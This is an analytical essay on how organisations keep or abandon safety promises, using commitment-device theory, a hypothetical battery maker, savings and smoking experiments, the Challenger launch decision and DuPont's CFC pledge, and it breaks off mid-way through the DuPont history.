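# Binding Commitments and Good Intentions: How Organisations Keep or Abandon Safety Promises under Pressure

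## Promises, intentions and binding commitments

Organisations that handle dangerous products often promise to put safety ahead of profit, speed or political favour. Some of these promises depend only on the will of the people who make them, while others are backed by a contract, a law or an independent body with power over the decision. Economists and philosophers have studied the difference since the 1950s, at first in bargaining and individual self-control and later in constitutions. Their ideas also apply to companies, but they need some changes, mainly because a company is made up of many people, who come and go.

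A hypothetical company makes batteries for houses. In January its directors announce that they will not sell a new model until an outside laboratory finds that it does not catch fire. In October the battery is still failing the test, a rival is selling a similar one, and the company has four months of cash left. If the directors wait, the company will probably go bankrupt, but selling the battery will probably cause some house fires.

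In January the directors had good intentions, meaning that they sincerely planned to act safely but only their own will held them to the plan. By announcing it they made a pledge, a public statement of what an organisation will do, whether or not anyone can enforce it. A precommitment goes further by removing a later option or making it less attractive, so that a foreseen temptation does not prevail. The directors could have given the laboratory the sole right to release the battery for sale, or signed a contract to pay a large sum if they sold it untested. Either arrangement would have been a commitment device, the specific means of binding them. With one in place, the promise might have become a credible commitment, which others have reason to believe because keeping it will be in the promiser's interest when the time comes. Political scientists apply the same idea to threats, as Slantchev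 (2005) does in *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment*.

In *Commitment Contracts*, Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009) use "commitment device" only for arrangements that help people carry out their own plans, not for those that aim to influence somebody else. Company commitments usually serve both purposes. A battery maker that makes a safety promise in January wants customers to believe it, and also wants protection against its own temptation to break it in October. The economists also grade commitments from hard to soft. A hard commitment carries a real economic penalty, which at the extreme is large enough to remove the option altogether. A soft one causes the person who breaks it little more than discomfort.

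### Time inconsistency

The directors' difficulty is called time inconsistency, which means that the plan that is best today will no longer look best when the time comes to carry it out. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, the philosopher Edward McClennen (1993) traces its formal study to a 1956 article by the economist Robert Strotz, who took the story of Ulysses and the Sirens as his epigraph. The Sirens' song lures sailors into danger. Ulysses wanted to hear it and still get home, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him.

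McClennen describes the problem using two moments of choice and three outcomes. In the battery case, the outcomes are *W* (the company waits of its own accord), *D* (it waits because a device forces it to, and pays for the device) and *U* (it sells the unsafe battery). In January the directors rank them *W* > *D* > *U*, but in October they prefer *U* to *W*. McClennen calls directors myopic if they overlook this reversal, plan for *W* and end up with *U*, the outcome they ranked last in January. Sophisticated directors predict what they will want in October, rule out *W* as unachievable, and pay for *D*.

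People can reverse their preferences without learning anything new. They give more weight to a reward as it gets closer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes how a small, immediate reward can overtake a larger, later one. In the same way, a company can come to put next month's payroll ahead of preventing a house fire three years away.

### When breaking a promise is a failure

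The directors might sell in October because their incentives have changed. They are the same people and know the same facts about the battery, but they now face ruin. They might also sell because investors have replaced the chief executive and half the board with people who never cared about the promise. Or they might sell because new information has shown that the promise was mistaken. For example, the laboratory might discover that its own equipment was overheating the cells and that the battery was safe.

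A binding commitment exists to prevent a sale caused by a change in incentives or people. Holding the company to a test that everyone now knows is faulty would protect nobody. In *Assure and Threaten*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1994) is more permissive. He accepts that a person may reasonably change course after the discovery of a mistake, an unexpected change in the situation, or a change in their own values. Allowing for changed values suits a private person better than a company, whose new values may simply be those of new owners.

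Bryan and colleagues use a hypothetical runner to show how binding can backfire. Before a ten-mile training session, she signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. If she underestimated how much running would hurt, the contract may push her to run miles that aren't worth the pain, or the pain may be so bad that she walks anyway and loses the money. Her choices alone do not reveal whether her judgement was better before the run or during it. Binding a later decision-maker therefore assumes that the earlier one had better judgement. That assumption seems reasonable when the later decision-maker will be short of cash, but weak when they will know far more about the danger.

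An escape clause, which states when the promiser may set a commitment aside, is one way to let an organisation act on what it learns, but it can also give the organisation an excuse. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, observed that a negotiator who wants to retreat from a commitment needs a persuasive reinterpretation of it. A company under pressure likewise has a strong reason to present a change in its incentives as something it has learned. The rival's battery is a hard case. It provides no evidence about whether the company's own battery burns, but the directors can argue that customers will now buy a dangerous battery from somebody, so waiting would not save any houses. The argument may be right, but the directors could have foreseen a rival in January and written down how they would respond.

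### Why losing an option can help

People sometimes give up an option to strengthen their bargaining position, even though having more options is usually better. In an essay that became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling argued that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school, and that he then saw it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

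His main example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Saying "not a dollar more" achieves little, because the seller knows that the buyer would still gain at $18,000. Suppose the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At $18,000 he would now gain $2,000 on the house but lose $5,000 on the bet, so he has good reason to refuse. If the seller can see the bet, he has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

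Schelling also saw that the seller could undo this commitment by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. The third party would have reason to accept, because he collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000. A penalty is therefore less binding when the person owed it can be persuaded to waive it.

A safety promise differs from the buyer's bet because its purpose is to reassure the other side. Schelling's example is the right to be sued, a legal privilege of corporations that sounds like a burden. Being open to lawsuits gives a company the power to make promises, because a company that no one could sue would struggle to borrow money or to sign contracts with anyone it might harm.

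### Binding oneself and binding others

The social theorist Jon Elster applied the idea to a person's own later self rather than to an opponent. His *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) treated self-binding as something people do to guard against lapses they can foresee. *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the opening chapter of his later book *Ulysses Unbound*, separates the reasons for self-binding from the means. People want protection against passion, changes in their preferences and time inconsistency. They get it by removing options, attaching penalties to them, delaying them, or keeping themselves ignorant that the options exist. Elster's *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (2003) distinguishes this kind of precommitment from the strategic kind that Schelling studied.

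Many writers have extended the idea of self-binding from persons to states. The chapter on constitutions in Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, who compared a king who tells his judges to disobey his unlawful commands to Ulysses, whose crew followed his original orders by refusing his later plea to be untied.

Elster came to doubt the comparison. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to the same book, Elster (2000) credits the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip with the remark that changed his mind: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view, and points out that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears.

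The doubt applies fully to companies. When founders write a safety rule into a company's charter, they may be binding themselves, but they may just as well be binding minority directors or future managers and investors. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, raises the same problem for constitutions, asking why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people alive now. *Ulysses Rebound*, a thesis on constitutional precommitment, calls this the "binding-others problem" and also discusses a "non-bindingness problem", the worry that such commitments do not really bind at all.

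A rule that binds others can still be legitimate. Laws bind people who never agreed to them, and a rule that protects householders from fire is justified whether or not the managers consent to it. But people who never chose a constraint have less reason to respect it and more reason to look for a way out. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay on the politics of self-binding, Krzysztof Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, the one who ordered them to tie him to the mast or the one who later orders them to release him. The battery company's engineers would face the same question in October, when they would have to choose between the January announcement and a new instruction to ship.

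### The case for good intentions

Several philosophers hold that a rational agent can often do without binding devices, which have drawbacks. McClennen points out that somebody has to pay for the device, that the person bound gives up freedom, and that an inflexible arrangement can do harm in circumstances nobody foresaw. Ulysses, for example, could not have dealt with a mutiny while tied to his mast.

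McClennen's alternative is resolute choice, in which an agent adopts a plan and carries it out without reconsidering at each step what would look best from there. New information about outcomes can still release the agent from the plan. In the battery case, resolute directors reach *W* without paying for the device. Critics reply that the directors will want to sell in October, and that a plan that ignores this is not feasible. McClennen answers that only the directors' habit of reconsidering prevents them from following the plan, and that they can change this habit once they see that it leaves them worse off. He concedes that his argument is weaker for agents who doubt their own capacity to choose rationally. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, suggests that if rational resoluteness is possible, paying to penalise one's own options may be "needlessly roundabout".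 She also notes that suitable devices can be hard to find, so a person who lacks one is not necessarily a hypocrite.

Gauthier reaches a similar conclusion with an example of two farmers who need each other's help with the harvest. The one whose crop ripens first will have no selfish reason to return the favour, because he is about to sell up and retire to Florida. If he reasons only from what will benefit him when his turn comes to help, he cannot sincerely promise to do so. His neighbour sees this, and both harvest alone. Gauthier concludes that it is rational to be someone who keeps such assurances, provided that keeping the assurance still leaves the person better off than if they had given none.

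That limit affects whether the battery company should keep its January pledge. Under Gauthier's test, the directors should keep it if it brought in loans and customers worth more than the delay costs. If keeping it means bankruptcy, and the company would have survived had it never promised, the test permits them to break it. Without such a limit, the doctrine has an ugly consequence, which Parfit (2001) illustrates with a man who has made himself ignore all threats because that disposition seemed likely to serve him best. He then faces a threat that will kill him if he ignores it, and on the view Gauthier once held, ignoring it is still rational.

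A more practical argument for intentions is that they cover cases the rule-makers did not foresee. The laboratory tests the battery for fire, but suppose an engineer notices that it leaks a toxic gas when wet. No contract mentions gas, so only someone who cares about the purpose of the promise will report the leak. McClennen argues that enforcement secures only partial compliance, costs money and reduces privacy and freedom, so effective institutions need people who accept the rules willingly. He calls this an "ethics of rules". For an organisation, this means culture and character, which no commitment device can replace.

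### Organisations replace their people

All these arguments assume that the person who makes a resolution in January is still there in October. McClennen's agent cooperates with her own later self, and both selves gain. A chief executive who arrives in August has made no resolution and given no assurance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets aside agents so "fragmented over time" that they have no lasting concerns, and allows that inconsistency may be inevitable for them. A company that has changed its board, its managers and its main shareholders is close to such an agent. An executive about to leave with a large payment resembles the farmer bound for Florida.

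Culture can outlast individuals, because staff train their successors. But whoever controls a company also controls hiring and promotion, and worried investors have most reason to remove a director who would rather let the firm fail than sell a dangerous battery. Pressure can therefore get well-intentioned people replaced, as well as tempt them to give way. Good intentions achieve things that commitment devices cannot, but they need protection from a change of management.

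### Five kinds of device

Economists have modelled commitment devices and tested them in experiments, but the basic types are easy to recognise. Most of the examples here are Schelling's.

- **Removing the option.** Two countries that want to keep an island out of military use destroy whatever makes it useful.
- **Penalties.** The house buyer arranges to lose $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000.
- **Handing over authority.** A board sends an agent to buy at $16,000 and not a cent more, then does not meet again for months.
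- **Giving hostages.** Rulers once handed over people they valued, whom the other side could harm if the agreement failed.
- **Public monitoring.** A union with other employers to face makes any retreat visible to them, and so stakes its reputation on standing firm.

The types of commitment often work together. A penalty works only if somebody notices the breach, and a transfer of authority achieves little if the original owner can take it back.

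### Four questions

The answers to four questions show how far a promise binds an organisation. With only the January announcement in place, the battery company's answers are those of a sincere organisation that has not bound itself.

- **What was the promise?** Schelling warned that loopholes and loosely defined limits weaken a commitment, because both sides may later prefer to look away. The company named an outside test, which is fairly precise, but did not define a pass.
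- **Who could change it?** The directors could, by a vote at any meeting.
- **Who could enforce it?** An enforcer is a person or body able to impose a cost on whoever breaks the commitment. The laboratory could report a failed test but had no power to stop a sale.
- **What did breaking it cost?** The company would lose some of its reputation, at a time when keeping the promise would probably cost it everything.

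## How commitment devices work and how they fail

Since the 1970s, economists have used formal models to work out the benefits and drawbacks of binding rules and who could enforce them. Most of the models concern governments, traders and savers, but much of the reasoning also applies to a company such as the battery maker.

### Rules and discretion

Suppose a government prefers that nobody live on a flood plain and announces that it will never build dams there. Once families have moved in, protecting them becomes the better policy. People foresee this, so they build houses there, and the government then builds the dams. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses this example to argue that a policymaker who always makes the best available decision can get worse results than one who must follow a rule.

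People decide where to live, how much to save or what wage to accept partly based on what they expect the government to do later. By the time the government acts, it can no longer influence those decisions, so it ignores the effect that people's correct predictions of its choice had on them. A government that could bind itself at the start would take that effect into account.

Their main application is inflation. In the version set out in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), unemployment falls below its normal rate only when inflation is higher than people expected:

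unemployment = *n* − *a* × (inflation − expected inflation)

Here *n* is the normal rate and *a* measures how strongly surprise inflation creates jobs. The government would like unemployment to be lower than normal, at *k* × *n*, where *k* is less than 1. It also dislikes inflation, with a weight of *g*. Once people have fixed their expectations, the government raises inflation until the benefit of a little more no longer exceeds the cost. But people predict this, so there is no surprise, and unemployment stays at *n*. The result is:

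inflation = *a* × (1 − *k*) × *n* / *g*

If the normal unemployment rate is 5%, the target is 3% (so *k* is 0.6), *a* is 0.5 and *g* is 0.25, then inflation is 4% and unemployment is still 5%. A government that could bind itself to zero inflation would have the same unemployment.

Unlike the battery directors, whose preferences reversed between January and October, the government in this model wants the same thing throughout and is not weak-willed. Kydland and Prescott stress that the case for rules does not depend on policymakers being "stupid or evil". Hiring better people may therefore not solve the problem for a company, because even conscientious directors may act as if they no longer need to earn the trust of customers who have already paid.

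The two economists recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker breaks them, and procedures that delay changes to the rules except in emergencies. For example, Congress could legislate rules that take effect only after two years. But the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that a simple rule cannot respond to unforeseen events, and may then do worse than discretion. Later economists showed that a government with a reputation to protect can sometimes keep inflation low without any rule. This works only while the future matters enough, so reputation may not restrain a company with only four months of cash.

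### Giving the decision to someone else

A government can also delegate the decision to someone with different priorities. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. In the example above, a banker who puts a weight of 1 on inflation, instead of 0.25, would produce inflation of 1% instead of 4%, with unemployment unchanged. The banker keeps inflation lower without having to resist temptation, because a little extra inflation does not appeal to them.

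The ideal central banker gives inflation a large but finite weight, because one who cares only about inflation will let employment swing too widely when a shock such as a jump in oil prices hits the economy. From the early 1990s, New Zealand, Sweden, the United Kingdom and other countries drew on this research to reform their central banks. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences considers such reforms arguably an important factor in the low inflation that followed. But countries that choose an independent central bank may already have voters who dislike inflation, so comparing countries does not settle whether independence itself lowers inflation.

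The battery company could likewise give a safety officer the sole power to release products, and choose someone who worries about fires more than the directors do. The officer would sometimes hold back a battery that was safe enough. A bigger problem is that the directors could dismiss the officer in October.

### Hostages

Commercial partners often bind themselves by putting something of value at risk. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) distinguishes commitments that support exchange from threats meant to pre-empt a rival. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) models a buyer who orders a product that the supplier can make cheaply only by investing in special equipment. The equipment is worthless to anyone else, and the buyer may cancel.

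Suppose the equipment costs 15 and making the product costs another 20. The buyer does not yet know what the product will be worth to them, but any value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. If the supplier gets paid only on delivery, it has to charge 50 to break even on average. The buyer then cancels whenever the product is worth less than 50 to them, even though it is worth making at any value above 20.

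Now suppose the buyer agrees to forfeit 15 to the supplier on cancelling. The supplier can lower the price to 35 and still break even. A buyer who values the product at 25 will still buy it, because buying loses 10 while cancelling loses 15. The buyer now cancels only when the value is below 20, which is exactly when production would be wasteful. The buyer's average gain rises from 12.5 to 17, so the buyer has reason to offer the hostage voluntarily.

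Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, states that a hostage binds only if the promiser would lose more by forfeiting it than they would gain by breaking the promise. He adds that a hostage can compensate the other side for a breach, and that offering one can signal that the promiser does not expect to be tempted. For example, a new employee who buys a house near the office makes leaving more expensive and also suggests that no other job offer is on the way.

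The person holding the hostage may also be tempted to find an excuse to keep it. A supplier who can keep the buyer's money might provoke a cancellation, or claim one on a technicality. Williamson illustrates a partial remedy with a king who loves his two daughters equally and has to give one as a hostage. The king should send the ugly one, because her captors will be less keen to keep her. A company that fears false accusations might similarly agree to pay its penalty to a charity instead of a rival, although a charity that gains little from a breach also has little reason to look for one.

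### Commitment against flexibility

All these devices are harder to design when the person they bind may learn something important later. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, studied a person who wants to save but will be tempted to spend. Before spending, the person will learn how much they need the money, but nobody else can verify that need. A complete ban on spending would prevent overspending but block urgent purchases, while complete freedom would allow both.

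If an outsider could verify a person's need to spend, a contract could allow spending whenever the need justified it. Without verification, the best arrangement always requires everyone above a certain level of need to save the same amount. Under a fairly mild condition on how needs vary, the whole arrangement is a minimum-savings rule, which still lets people save more if they choose.

To see why, suppose that real needs run from 0 to 100 and that temptation makes every need feel a quarter larger. Anyone with a real need above 80 will then act as if it were above 100, the highest possible need. Giving these people a choice only lets them overspend, so the rule should treat them alike. People with smaller needs also overspend a little, but their choices carry enough information about their needs to make some freedom worthwhile. The best rule starts to bind somewhat below 80 and becomes stricter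 as temptation grows.

Two features of the model limit how far it supports strict rules. First, if real needs have no upper limit and extreme ones are common enough, complete freedom can be the best policy. Second, the main results cover rules that remove choices, but it is sometimes better to leave a choice open and charge for it. Ambrus and Egorov use the same model to show that the best contract can include a penalty for early withdrawal. People do pay such penalties in practice, mostly when they run short of cash.

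Amador and colleagues also apply their results to citizens who value public spending and governments that value it even more. In that setting, the minimum-savings rule becomes a cap on spending. The equivalent for the battery company would be a minimum amount of fire testing that managers could not reduce. Halac and Yared (2022), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement*, add that penalties for governments have an upper limit. Under their conditions, the best rule is a deficit limit with the largest feasible penalty for any violation. Breaking the limit after a severe shock is best only if the available penalties are weak and such shocks are rare.

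### A worked example

A numerical version of the battery company's problem shows how the same penalty can help at first and do harm later. In 90% of cases the battery is dangerous. Selling it is then worth 100 to the managers but −50 by the firm's original valuation, which the directors used in January. Waiting is worth 0. In the other 10% of cases the promise proves mistaken, because the battery is safe and the test is faulty. Waiting is then worth −400 and selling is worth 0, both to the managers and by the original valuation. Only the managers know which case they are in.

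With intentions alone, the managers always sell, and the firm loses 50 in 90% of cases, an average of 45. With an unbreakable promise they never sell, and the firm loses 400 in 10% of cases, an average of 40. The promise is only slightly better, and it would be worse if it proved mistaken in 12% of cases instead of 10%. The firm would then lose an average of 48 with the promise and 44 with intentions alone.

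Now suppose the managers can sell if they pay a penalty of 120, which also counts as a loss to the firm. They wait when the battery is dangerous, because selling would gain only 100, and sell when the test is faulty, because waiting would lose 400. The firm loses 120 in 10% of cases, an average of 12. Any penalty between 100 and 400 would lead the managers to choose correctly in both cases, and one just above 100 costs the firm least.

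Then the market grows, and selling a dangerous battery brings the managers 1,000. The sale is still worth −50 by the original valuation, because the fires are just as bad. The managers sell in every case and pay 120 each time. The firm loses 170 in 90% of cases and 120 in the rest, an average of 165. That is much worse than making no promise, because the firm pays the penalty and the fires still happen.

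| Arrangement | Result when managers gain 100 | Result when managers gain 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Intentions alone | −45 | −45 |
| Unbreakable promise | −40 | −40 |
| Penalty of 120 | −12 | −165 |
| Unbreakable promise, lifted if an outsider confirms a mistake | 0 | 0 |

Raising the penalty does not restore the old result. The penalty would have to exceed 1,000 to stop dangerous sales, but any penalty above 400 also stops the managers from selling when the test is faulty, so the firm would be back at −40. The firm can do better only with some way to tell a dangerous product from a faulty test, which is why an escape clause with an independent judge is valuable.

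The last row contains zeros because the judge is assumed to cost nothing and make no mistakes. If the judge wrongly allowed one in ten dangerous sales and wrongly blocked one in ten safe ones, the firm would lose an average of 4.5 from dangerous sales and 4 from needless waiting. The total of 8.5 is still less than the smallest loss under the penalty of 120. The calculation also counts the penalty as a pure loss. If the money went to families whose houses burned, it would partly compensate them, but it would not have prevented the fires.

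### Promises that depend on rivals

So far the company has had no competitors. In the table below, two firms each have an unsafe battery and decide whether to wait or sell. Each cell shows how much the outcome is worth to each firm's managers and how many house fires follow.

| | Firm B waits | Firm B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A waits** | A gets 3, B gets 3; no fires | A gets 0, B gets 5; 8 fires |
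| **Firm A sells** | A gets 5, B gets 0; 8 fires | A gets 1, B gets 1; 10 fires |

Without any promises, each firm does better by selling whatever the other does. Both sell, each gets 1, and there are ten fires.

If A makes a binding unilateral promise to wait, B still prefers to sell, because selling brings it 5 instead of 3. A gets nothing, and the number of fires falls from ten to eight. The excuse that somebody else would have sold the product is therefore mostly right in this example, though A's promise saves two houses. With other numbers, it might save more, or none.

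Suppose instead that A binds itself to wait for as long as B waits, and to sell if B sells. This conditional promise works better because B now gets 3 for waiting and 1 for selling, so B waits too and there are no fires. But B has to believe that A won't sell first to get 5, so A still needs a device that stops it from selling while B waits. A must also be able to see whether B is selling and respond before B has taken the market.

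An escape clause affects the two promises differently. If A adds a clause to its unilateral promise releasing A when a rival sells, the promise becomes conditional. The AI developer Anthropic put a clause about rivals into its safety policy in 2024. A's clause protects it from ruin and may deter B from selling. But if B is going to sell anyway, the clause raises the number of fires from eight to ten. If A's managers decide for themselves whether a rival has sold, they can also use the clause as an excuse to sell.

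A conditional promise already releases a firm if a rival breaks its own, so any further escape clause affects everyone who relies on the promise. Suppose ten firms each promise to wait as long as all the others do, but each may also leave if it judges the situation urgent. One firm that leaves by mistake could then release the other nine. If each firm has a 5% chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that all ten stay is only about 60%.

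Trade agreements deal with a similar problem by making some departures from a commitment harder than others. Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, describe how members of the World Trade Organization may set any tariff below an agreed cap. To exceed the cap, a government must verify that circumstances justify it. Verification is costly, so the agreement requires it only for larger departures.

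### Experiments with savers and smokers

Researchers have tested commitment devices on individuals in randomised trials, several of them in the Philippines. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a bank they worked with. They offered 710 of these clients, chosen at random, an account that locked their money away until they reached a date or savings goal of their own choosing. The account paid no extra interest, so its only attraction was the lock. An escape clause let clients withdraw early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, if they brought documents to prove it.

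Of the clients who received the offer, 202 (28%) opened an account. After a year, average bank savings among all those offered an account, including those who declined, had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group. Women whose survey answers suggested that they were impatient now but expected to be patient later were more likely to sign up, as one would expect if people use such devices to guard against their own time inconsistency.

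In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers an account where they could deposit their own money for six months. They got it back if they then passed a urine test for nicotine; otherwise it went to charity. Only 11% accepted. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than those who did not, and a surprise test at twelve months found a similar difference. If the offer affected only the people who accepted it, it raised their chance of passing by roughly 27 percentage points. Most of those who accepted still failed and lost their deposits.

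Anett John's *When Commitment Fails* (2020) is the closest of these experiments to the worked example. John offered bank clients an account with regular instalments and let them choose their penalty for defaulting. About 27% of the clients signed up, and 55% of this group defaulted. The explanation that best fitted her data was that defaulters had chosen penalties too small to overcome their temptation. People who seemed fully aware of their inconsistency were less likely to sign up, and less likely to default if they did sign up. Those who seemed only partially aware tended to choose small penalties and then default.

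On average, the product raised bank savings about four times as much as an account that only restricted withdrawals. But most clients broke their promise and paid a penalty, much like the battery company after its market had grown.

### From individuals to organisations

Some of this evidence should carry over to companies. Directors, like other people, underestimate future temptation, and many people decline a binding device when offered one. The savings account also shows that a strict rule can allow exceptions, provided that someone other than the person bound by it decides whether the evidence is good enough.

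Other findings apply less well to companies. John's clients set their own penalties and paid them with their own money. A company's penalty usually falls on its shareholders, while a manager who gets a bonus for launching on time may lose nothing. In the worked example, the managers bore the whole penalty of 120. If they bore only a quarter of it, they would lose 30 by selling and gain 100, so they would sell.

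Companies also have a reason to choose weak penalties. A saver gains little by appearing committed, but a company's promise can attract customers, recruits and lenders. In the short run, the company gains most from a promise that looks strict but constrains it little. A bank also held the savers' money and followed a written procedure, and the smokers took a chemical test that did not depend on anyone's opinion. Many safety promises have neither an independent custodian nor a clear test.

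Researchers cannot randomly assign large companies to different charters and compare how they behave in a crisis. The evidence on organisations therefore comes mainly from case histories, in which companies that accept strong constraints may differ from others in many ways besides their charters. The experiments show that commitment devices can change behaviour and that people often choose bad ones, but they do not provide an effect size that can be applied to a board of directors.

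### How devices fail

The simplest failure happens when the promiser can amend the rule. The battery directors could announce a huge penalty in January and vote to cancel it in October. Requiring a delay before any change takes effect, as Kydland and Prescott proposed for Congress, helps because the temptation may pass in the meantime. Requiring the consent of someone who does not share the temptation also helps. Neither safeguard helps much if the directors can replace that person, or keep the rule's wording and change its definitions.

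Many safety promises are if-then commitments, in which an organisation agrees to take a stated action if a stated condition is met. These can fail because nobody ever declares that the condition has been met. A company that has promised to stop sales if a battery is "unsafe" can commission another study, question the last one or narrow the definition, all without openly breaking its word. The remedy is to name the test, the date and the person who decides, and to state what happens if the result is unclear. If sales continue while the result is unclear, managers have little reason to resolve the uncertainty.

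Even a clear trigger loses its force when **waivers become routine**. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the solid rocket boosters of NASA's space shuttle, and after several flights engineers found that hot gas had eroded the rings. In July 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of the erosion. According to the report of the presidential commission on the *Challenger* accident (1986), the manager responsible then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. Each safe return made the next waiver seem more reasonable, although the joint was no safer.

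The evening before *Challenger*'s launch on 28 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, warned that cold weather could stop the O-rings from sealing. The company advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). NASA officials challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion. During it, one manager told the head of engineering to put on his management hat. The company then reversed its advice over its engineers' objections. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

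The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position "to accommodate a major customer". The managers and the NASA officials maintained that the temperature data had been inconclusive. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), argued that NASA had gradually come to accept the damage as normal and had not knowingly broken its rules. Whichever account is right, the contractor whose advice could have stopped the launch depended on NASA for business, and the burden of proof had shifted to the engineers, who had to show that launching was unsafe.

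**The enforcer may also give way.** It may be captured and come to serve the organisation it is supposed to check. A laboratory that earns a third of its income from the battery company will hesitate to fail its products. Even an honest enforcer may forgive a breach because punishment has become unattractive. A lender that could demand immediate repayment, for instance, may fear bankrupting the company and losing its money. Like Schelling's house seller, a company can often offer its enforcer something better than the agreed penalty. The hostage models assume that whoever holds the hostage will keep it after a breach. If that is not in the holder's own interest, the promise depends on the holder's intentions.

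A device can also fail because **the company outgrows the penalty**. A fixed sum that would have deterred a small firm may be trivial once its product is worth billions, as in the worked example. Raub's condition therefore has to hold when the company is tempted to break its promise, not only when the promise is made. A penalty linked to revenue will keep pace better, but it may also deter the company from abandoning a promise that really is mistaken. When the gain from breaking a promise is very large, taking away the company's power to decide may be more reliable than any penalty.

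Finally, **the rule may cover the wrong thing**. The company might promise not to sell a particular model, then sell the same cells under another name. It might design the battery to pass the laboratory's test without making it safer in a real house. Savers can similarly lock money in one account while borrowing elsewhere. Broader wording makes evasion harder but leaves more room to argue about what counts as a breach. A precise rule needs somebody with the authority to update it as products change, but if the people it is meant to bind hold that authority, they can use it to escape the rule.

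## DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs

In the mid-1970s the American chemical company DuPont promised to stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) if credible evidence showed that they endangered health. On 24 March 1988 it announced that it would phase them out, twenty days after its chairman had told three senators that the evidence did not justify large cuts. Researchers disagree about why DuPont made that decision.

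CFCs are cheap, stable chemicals that do not burn and are barely toxic. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, blow plastic foam and clean electronics. DuPont sold them as Freon and was the world's largest producer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, its 1988 CFC sales were $600 million, about a quarter of the world's supply. Smith (1998) notes in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy* that this was about 2% of DuPont's total sales.

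In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that the stability of CFCs made them dangerous. Because almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, they drift up to the stratosphere, where they release chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Stratospheric ozone blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so losing it would mean more skin cancer and cataracts, but nobody had yet measured any loss.

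### What DuPont promised

DuPont made its promise in newspaper advertisements and before Congress. Smith quotes the advertisements, in which the chairman wrote that DuPont was "prepared to stop production" if "reputable evidence" showed that some CFCs caused a health hazard by depleting ozone. DuPont told Congress more firmly that it "will stop production" if "credible scientific data" showed a threat to health. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) quotes a third version, from a physics magazine, that also covered threats to the environment.

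This was an if-then commitment, the form that AI companies later used for promises to pause development. Both the condition and the promised action were vague. DuPont did not say how much ozone loss would count, whether a prediction would be enough without a measurement, who would decide, or when the evidence would be reviewed. "Stop" could mean closing the plants at once or running them down over a decade.

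DuPont alone could therefore decide whether the condition had been met, and it could withdraw the promise at any time because no contract or law bound the company to it. Congress could ban CFCs with or without a promise. Breaking the promise would have done some damage to DuPont's reputation, which mattered because the company sold chemicals to the public and lobbied the government about them.

Smith argues that DuPont should have published objective standards of proof and stood by them. A numerical threshold would have been hard to set in 1975, but DuPont could easily have named a body to judge the evidence. A federal task force did so that year when it recommended restricting CFCs if a National Academy of Sciences study confirmed the task force's assessment. In Smith's view, DuPont's vague promise earned it credibility and helped to stall regulation. The company did ask Congress to wait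 two or three years for better science.

There is also some evidence that the company was sincere. In 1972, two years before Molina and Rowland published, it invited the world's other producers to investigate what happened to these gases in the atmosphere. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that the resulting programme spent at least $20 million on research at universities and government laboratories.

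### The aerosol ban and the end of substitute research

Consumers acted before regulators did. In 1975 the maker of Johnson Wax announced it would remove CFCs from its aerosols, and other brands followed. The United States then banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. By Smith's account, DuPont lost a third of its CFC business but kept selling CFCs for aerosols in countries that still allowed them. The American industry then had more factories than it needed, and Maxwell and Briscoe found that inflation-adjusted prices did not rise for more than a decade.

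In 1980, after the National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16%, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider controls. DuPont did not treat the prediction as the evidence it had promised to act on, and helped to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a trade group that opposed the controls. The new Reagan administration had little interest in regulating CFCs, and by 1983 the Academy had cut its estimate to between 2% and 4%.

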